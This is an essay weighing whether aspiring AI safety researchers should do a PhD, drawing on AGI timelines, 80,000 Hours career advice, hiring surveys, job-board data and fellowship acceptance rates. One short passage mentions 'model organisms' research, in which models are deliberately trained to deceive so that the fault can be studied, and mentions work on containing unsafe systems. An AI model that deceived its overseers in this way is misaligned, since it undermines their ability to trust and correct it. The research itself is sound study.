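Hilton wrote that a PhD is "practically the default" for research leads, mainly because students practise setting and carrying out their own research agenda. He advised people to consider how good the supervisor is, whether the topic would help with safety, and how well they cope with working alone for long periods.

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan explain in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* how a good supervisor helps students learn to judge research ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often see immediately whether it is promising. A student who proposes ideas to a supervisor every week therefore gets far more practice than one who has to finish each project to learn whether the idea was good. The three writers think people learn engineering faster in companies but seldom get to try out their own ideas there.

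Hilton argued that the decision "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". He thought it plausible that AI would transform society by the end of the 2030s, which might be a reason to start work immediately. But he thought most people would gain more by choosing a path that suited them than they'd lose through delay. He also argued that estimates of when AI will arrive are very uncertain, that doctoral students do useful work, and that they can drop out if timelines turn out to be short.

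A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to test this. Suppose a PhD multiplies someone's later impact by *m*, and a share *s* of their chance to have an impact remains after the delay. If their work during the PhD has no impact, the PhD increases their expected impact when *m* × *s* is greater than 1. With *m* = 2 and *s* = 0.7, the result is 1.4, so the PhD is worth doing. If AI is likely to arrive sooner and *s* is only 0.4, the result is 0.8, and the same PhD reduces their expected impact.

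Personal fit mostly determines *m*, while timelines determine *s*. For someone whose *m* is 5, the PhD is worth doing at both values of *s*, and for someone whose *m* is 1, it isn't worth doing at either. Hilton is right about both people. But for anyone with an *m* between about 1.4 and 2.5, whether the PhD is worth doing depends on which timeline is correct.

Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, had already done a similar calculation with real forecasts in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), a post Hilton linked to. He used predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Lawsen excluded the 9% and divided 41 by 91 to get 45%.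 If work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay would leave 45% of a career's value, so the PhD would have to multiply impact by a little more than two. Lawsen didn't trust the forecasts much, and the calculation is crude because it counts the chance that AGI arrives after graduation but ignores how many working years would come between the two.

In a reply, Tristan Cook agreed that fit was important but said Lawsen hadn't shown what his title claimed. Cook accepted that timelines in 2023 might be long enough for most people to ignore them, but said Lawsen should then explain how his advice would change if they shortened. Cook thought timelines had already shortened enough that fewer people should do PhDs. Lawsen answered that he didn't think it sensible to decide centrally how many people should take each path. This misses Cook's main point, which also applies to one person deciding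 alone, because a lower *s* means that person needs a higher *m*.

Todd, who wrote the 2021 review, thought the 45% figure understated the urgency because it treated a year's work as equally valuable whenever it happened. He expected the field still to be growing by 10–20% a year or more when the danger arrived, so people who helped to build it early would add more. An extra year of labour now might be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of labour ten years later. Growth of 10–20% a year multiplies a field's size by 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of his range needs faster growth. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people can't do in one year what ten people could do in ten. Todd accepted that moving a median forecast from 25 years to 20 would hardly matter, but thought the probability of AI arriving within ten years could matter a lot.

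Lawsen replied that other omissions had the opposite effect. Work after AGI might still be worth something, and researchers will understand dangerous systems better as they get closer to building them. Research leads may become more useful as the field fills with junior people who need direction. A PhD also replaces the most junior years of a career, which are probably the least productive, without delaying the later ones. Todd conceded that he should have mentioned reasons why later work could be more valuable. Neither estimated the combined effect, so it isn't clear whether 45% is too high or too low.

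The calculation changes if the student does useful work during the PhD. Someone who went straight into a job could use the share of the chance that the student loses to delay, 1 − *s*. If the student's research is worth a fraction *f* of what they would have done in that job, the PhD is the better choice when *m* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*) is greater than 1. With *m* = 2 and *s* = 0.4, the total is 0.8 + 0.6*f*, so the PhD is better if *f* is above a third. If the research is as good as the work in the job, *f* is 1 and the PhD is better whenever *m* is above 1, however soon AI arrives. Hilton thought doctoral research could be this good with the right mentor, environment and topic, partly because newcomers to any job spend their first couple of years learning the basics.

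This is the best of his reasons, but it may fail when it is most needed. Lawsen pointed out that if AGI is close, it will probably come from scaling up existing systems, and academics find it harder to work on the most advanced models. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a doctorate in Germany, describes regularly abandoning ideas for lack of computing power, though some work, such as interpretability research, is possible on smaller models. So *f* is likely to be low when *s* is low. On the other hand, the same piece notes that a safety researcher who takes a PhD place may displace someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher anyway.

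Hilton's argument that uncertainty reduces the expected harm from delay is weaker. It holds for people who expect AI to arrive before they graduate, because they might have more time than they think. For people who expect it in the late 2030s, more uncertainty makes it more likely to arrive during the PhD, so the expected harm increases. The delay can also be longer than the degree, since an applicant who needs two years as a research assistant before a six-year PhD won't graduate for eight years. Even successful applicants have to wait for the academic year to begin. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, put that wait at almost a year, but recommended applying anyway because safety jobs were so competitive.

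Dropping out limits the loss only if students do it in time. Batty had warned in 2017 that those who leave before finishing lose most of the value of the degree. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that many students who should quit don't, partly because quitting feels like failure. Its author was able to leave because of an earlier commitment to reconsider. Lawsen added that if people only learn that time is short when AGI arrives, it will be too late to switch.

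Hilton's main source and one of his reviewers both gave timelines more weight than he did. Rogers-Smith thought PhDs "don't look good" if AGI is five years away, because students probably won't do useful work in time, but saw less of a problem if it is 15 years away. Gleave and colleagues also found the path to becoming a research lead unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years. They thought it looked much stronger if transformative AI is ten years away, because someone could train for five years and still have about five left to lead research.

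## Revisions and the test of the job market (2024–2026)

80,000 Hours has edited Hilton's 2023 review but does not seem to have replaced it. The page lists its last update as August 2024, but it must have changed since, because it links to podcast episodes recorded well after that date and uses the name Coefficient Giving for the organisation's largest funder, which adopted that name in late 2025. The review was still on the site in August 2026.

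### Edits to the review

The original wording survives in a 2023 copy on the EA Forum, *AI safety technical research career review*. Most edits since then are small. Under threat modelling, 80,000 Hours added work on "model organisms" of misalignment, a term borrowed from biology. Researchers deliberately train a model to have a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, and then study how the fault arises and whether known methods remove it. 80,000 Hours also added research on containing systems that may be unsafe.

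80,000 Hours added the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research to the list of organisations and removed the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. In 2023 Hilton had mentioned ARENA only as a programme that used his brother's curriculum. The review now also suggests it as a course for learning about safety. MATS was one of the few structured ways into theoretical research that Hilton had suggested to newcomers. 80,000 Hours has removed that suggestion and now describes the MATS mentors as working mainly on empirical research.

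Several edits concern AI companies. "Labs" became "companies" in most places, and "Recommended organisations" became "Key organisations". The page used to call Anthropic "an AI safety company" and now calls it "a safety-focused AI company". The entry on OpenAI no longer mentions Leike or the superalignment team he helped lead. These edits fit 80,000 Hours' growing distrust of AI companies in 2024. However, the page still lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three places to learn empirical research.

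Other parts are old. The pay figure of $222,000 is from 2020. The estimate of 300 researchers remains, though 80,000 Hours now says it dates from 2022. The page still includes the claim that it is plausible AI will transform society "by the end of the 2030s", and the argument that the decision to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines. One of the newer links is to an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra about AI companies' plans to use AI to make AI safe, but the advice on PhDs doesn't address what such plans would mean for someone who graduates in the 2030s.

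### Shorter timelines and a wider choice of jobs

80,000 Hours' newer material is more urgent. On 20 March 2025 the organisation announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025) that it would concentrate on AGI. It would keep its articles on other problems online but write very few new ones, because its staff thought most of the best ways to do good with a career now involved AI. They thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030.

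80,000 Hours has since softened that date. A footnote to the version of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) on its own site explains that "by 2030" became "within the next decade" after January 2026. The staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they put neither probability above 50%. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 would graduate in 2032, in the middle of the likelier period. A reader who relied on the career review might expect to have most of the decade left.

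In June 2025, 80,000 Hours published *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources. It links to Hilton's review for advice on how to enter the field, so 80,000 Hours evidently still considered the review usable. The list includes ten fellowships, which fund newcomers to do research under a mentor for a few months. It also names nine technical safety organisations, none of which is Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

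Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote a guide in 2026 to getting into AI safety in three months. He suggests reading for about half an hour a day, testing your skills on small projects, talking to people in the field and applying early for jobs and fellowships. The reading comes to about 45 hours, far less than the few hundred hours allowed for reproducing a single paper in DeepMind's test for research engineers. Beard is writing for people going into every kind of AI safety job and says that research needs more specialised knowledge, so his advice is consistent with Hilton's. He also warns that people without relevant experience may need to spend a year in another job first.

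Beard reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. That would be better evidence if he had also said how many people followed them and didn't find work.

Benjamin Todd recommended the guide in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026, when his book *80,000 Hours* was about to come out. The book is a revised edition of the organisation's career guide, with what 80,000 Hours describes as a big new section on AI. Todd told Qureshi that people had too often treated AI risk as a single technical problem for researchers. He wanted more people in operations, communications and government, and thought many of them could move within a couple of months. He still considered misalignment and loss of control probably the most important and neglected risks, and still wanted more technical researchers. His 2021 review had described a path that ideally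 led to running a research team, but in 2026 he was telling most of his audience that they could help without doing research.

### What employers want

Part of Todd's case comes from a 2025 survey in which he and Conor Barnes questioned 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Barnes summarised the answers in an 80,000 Hours newsletter, *Survey results*. Several leaders thought that an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, or a fellowship, could teach talented people enough about AI safety to get hired. Barnes excluded technical research jobs in brackets, which readers of Hilton's review could easily miss and so conclude that a short course would be enough for those jobs too.

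These leaders had the most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. This supports Todd's view that the field needs more than researchers, but researchers could still be scarce, even if less so than these groups. Barnes also didn't say how many leaders gave each answer.

A second set of interviews, which John Teichman conducted for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, concentrated on technical work. He spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman presented the results as impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial for hiring, because it trains researchers for these employers and was asking for donations.

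The main finding, that organisations have too few senior people to supervise junior ones, is more credible, partly because it agrees with what Hilton wrote in 2023. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so an organisation with money to spend may still turn good applicants away. It hires people who need little supervision. In judging applicants, it relies heavily on having worked with them or on a reference from a researcher it trusts, and gives little weight to general praise from a professor.

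This makes some of Hilton's suggestions more useful than others. A replicated paper on GitHub shows that someone can code, but it doesn't give them a referee. The leaders in the 2025 survey strongly recommended publishing one's work, and this may well help to attract a mentor or get an interview. But working on a project with an established safety researcher now looks like a better use of the same 300 hours than replicating a paper alone.

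The interviews are less encouraging for new engineers. Some teams at AI companies now use AI agents to build entire software features. Experienced engineers notice when the agents' code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and leave others to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

Hilton's advice to become a very good software engineer, usually at a large technology company, still makes sense. His suggestion that strong engineers apply immediately has become less reliable for people outside the AI companies. For jobs that put safety research into products, these companies tend to choose their own engineers, who already know the systems. Andy Jones's test of adding a feature to a major machine learning library is also out of date, because an AI agent may be able to write the feature. A better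 test would be whether the engineer can tell when the feature is badly built.

MATS calls people who run experiments on an existing research programme "iterators", and people who create new programmes "connectors". Employers mostly wanted iterators in late 2025, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, the case for Hilton's view that research leads have more impact is even stronger, but his advice to become one by starting as a contributor and moving up is less useful, because there may be fewer junior contributor jobs.

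These are forecasts. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, Teichman said they hadn't formally checked, but his impression was that it had been right about the direction.

Job advertisements show what employers were looking for. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills it required. Many postings had more than one tag, so the shares of postings with each tag add up to more than 100%.

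| Skill | All postings | Postings at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37.1% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% |

The second column covers 645 postings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Research was the most common skill overall, which supports Hilton's emphasis on it, although about a quarter of the research postings were also tagged as policy. At the AI companies, the most common skill was information security, which Hilton's review barely covers.

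These figures cover only the jobs 80,000 Hours chose to list, so they don't show that half of the jobs at AI companies are in security. Since mid-2024, 80,000 Hours has limited OpenAI's listings to security and direct safety work. Employers also fill some jobs without advertising them, and one advertisement can cover several vacancies. Still, 80,000 Hours thought these security jobs worth recommending, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that few programmes train people for them.

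### Fellowships and the size of the field

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also shows how competitive the main route into the field has become. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the author's own then-unpublished research. About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer programme (MATS, 2026). It usually takes about 120 fellows per cohort and has about 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so roughly one applicant in 18 would get a place. In summer 2022, it accepted a third of applicants. With nearly as many mentors as fellows, MATS can't expand much without finding more mentors.

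Low acceptance rates exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, since the same people apply to several programmes. The review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Its author thinks fellowships reject some good candidates because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well.

Despite this, the author expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. The best recent count of the field, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), puts technical AI safety at the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in September 2025, with another 500 in non-technical work. One year's graduates would therefore outnumber the technical workforce by more than three to one. Not all of them would be looking for a job, since some people do two or more fellowships and others go back to a degree.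 But even if only a quarter were, there would be at least 500 new applicants in a field that was growing by about 21%, or some 130 jobs, a year.

The count is rough. Its author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. Apart Research appears in the table twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Commenters thought the total was too low, because it leaves out academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and probably many researchers in China. If so, there are more jobs than the comparison with fellowships implies, though many are in places where fellows don't usually look.

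The same author had estimated about 300 technical workers in 2022, so the field roughly doubled in three years. It remained tiny compared with AI development. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* guessed that capabilities work was growing by 30–40% a year, which would mean that safety was falling further behind. Hilton's claim that the problem is neglected therefore still holds, but this doesn't make it easier for a newcomer to find a job. Todd told Qureshi that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate the projects would take about four to eight years, but METR would need people who can run them, and most new graduates can't.

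Those who do get into a good programme seem to do well. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded an organisation in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that MATS is prestigious and may place people better than most fellowships do. MATS also chooses its fellows from a very large pool, and some of them would have found jobs without the programme.

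There seems to be no comparable figure for people who followed Hilton's review. 80,000 Hours tracks changes of plan and job placements, but a staff member said on the EA Forum that much of the data contains personal details or belongs to others who haven't agreed to its release. 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 covers metrics for the organisation as a whole. People outside the organisation can't tell how many readers tried the route, how long it took them or how many gave up.

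### Automated research and the PhD

Todd's interview raises a more basic problem for anyone planning several years of training. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, and he thought many people at the leading AI companies agreed. Forecasters whose records he trusted had told him in February that there was about a 10% chance of this automation beginning in 2026. Company staff see the newest systems first, but their firms' value depends on rapid progress, and their agreement with each other isn't independent evidence.

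Suppose Clark is right and human research becomes worthless as soon as AI can do it. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 would have at most a 40% chance of graduating in time. If their doctoral research was worth nothing in itself, the degree would have to make their later work at least two and a half times as valuable to be worth the delay, which few degrees could do. But if human research kept half its value after automation, the degree would need to make their later work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, however soon automation came, which is achievable for many people who want to lead research.

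So the value of human work after automation matters as much as when automation happens. Todd used radiologists to show how a job can survive partial automation. AI reads scans well, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on scans, and their employment in the United States has risen. Safety researchers might similarly spend more time choosing questions and checking results while AI runs the experiments. The comparison holds only while there is some part of the job that AI cannot do. Todd also expected that, after full automation, each company could run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers and perhaps make five years of progress in one year. The period in which people and AI work well together could be short.

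AI had not reached that stage in May 2026. Todd told Qureshi that it was very good at software engineering tasks lasting several hours, but still far from being able to do most jobs. The employers who spoke to MATS a few months earlier still relied on experienced engineers to catch AI agents' design mistakes, and expected research taste and strategic judgement to matter more as AI took over routine work.

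Teichman called research taste perhaps the most essential skill to develop, and the most elusive. Gleave and colleagues had argued that a good doctoral supervisor helps students acquire it. Automation may therefore make a PhD more valuable to students who finish in time, while making it less likely that they will. It isn't clear which effect is larger, because a student who starts in 2027 will graduate in about 2032, when employers will be using later models than they were in 2025.

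Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone should plan for the earliest date, and that people should also consider when they will have the most influence. A new graduate has little influence now and may reasonably prepare for a slower scenario, whereas a senior government official can already do a great deal. On that reasoning, a 22-year-old with an excellent supervisor still has a good case for a PhD, while an experienced engineer with an offer from a safety team would usually do better to take the job. The student's choice of topic now matters more than Hilton implied, because human researchers may be able to contribute most before 2032.
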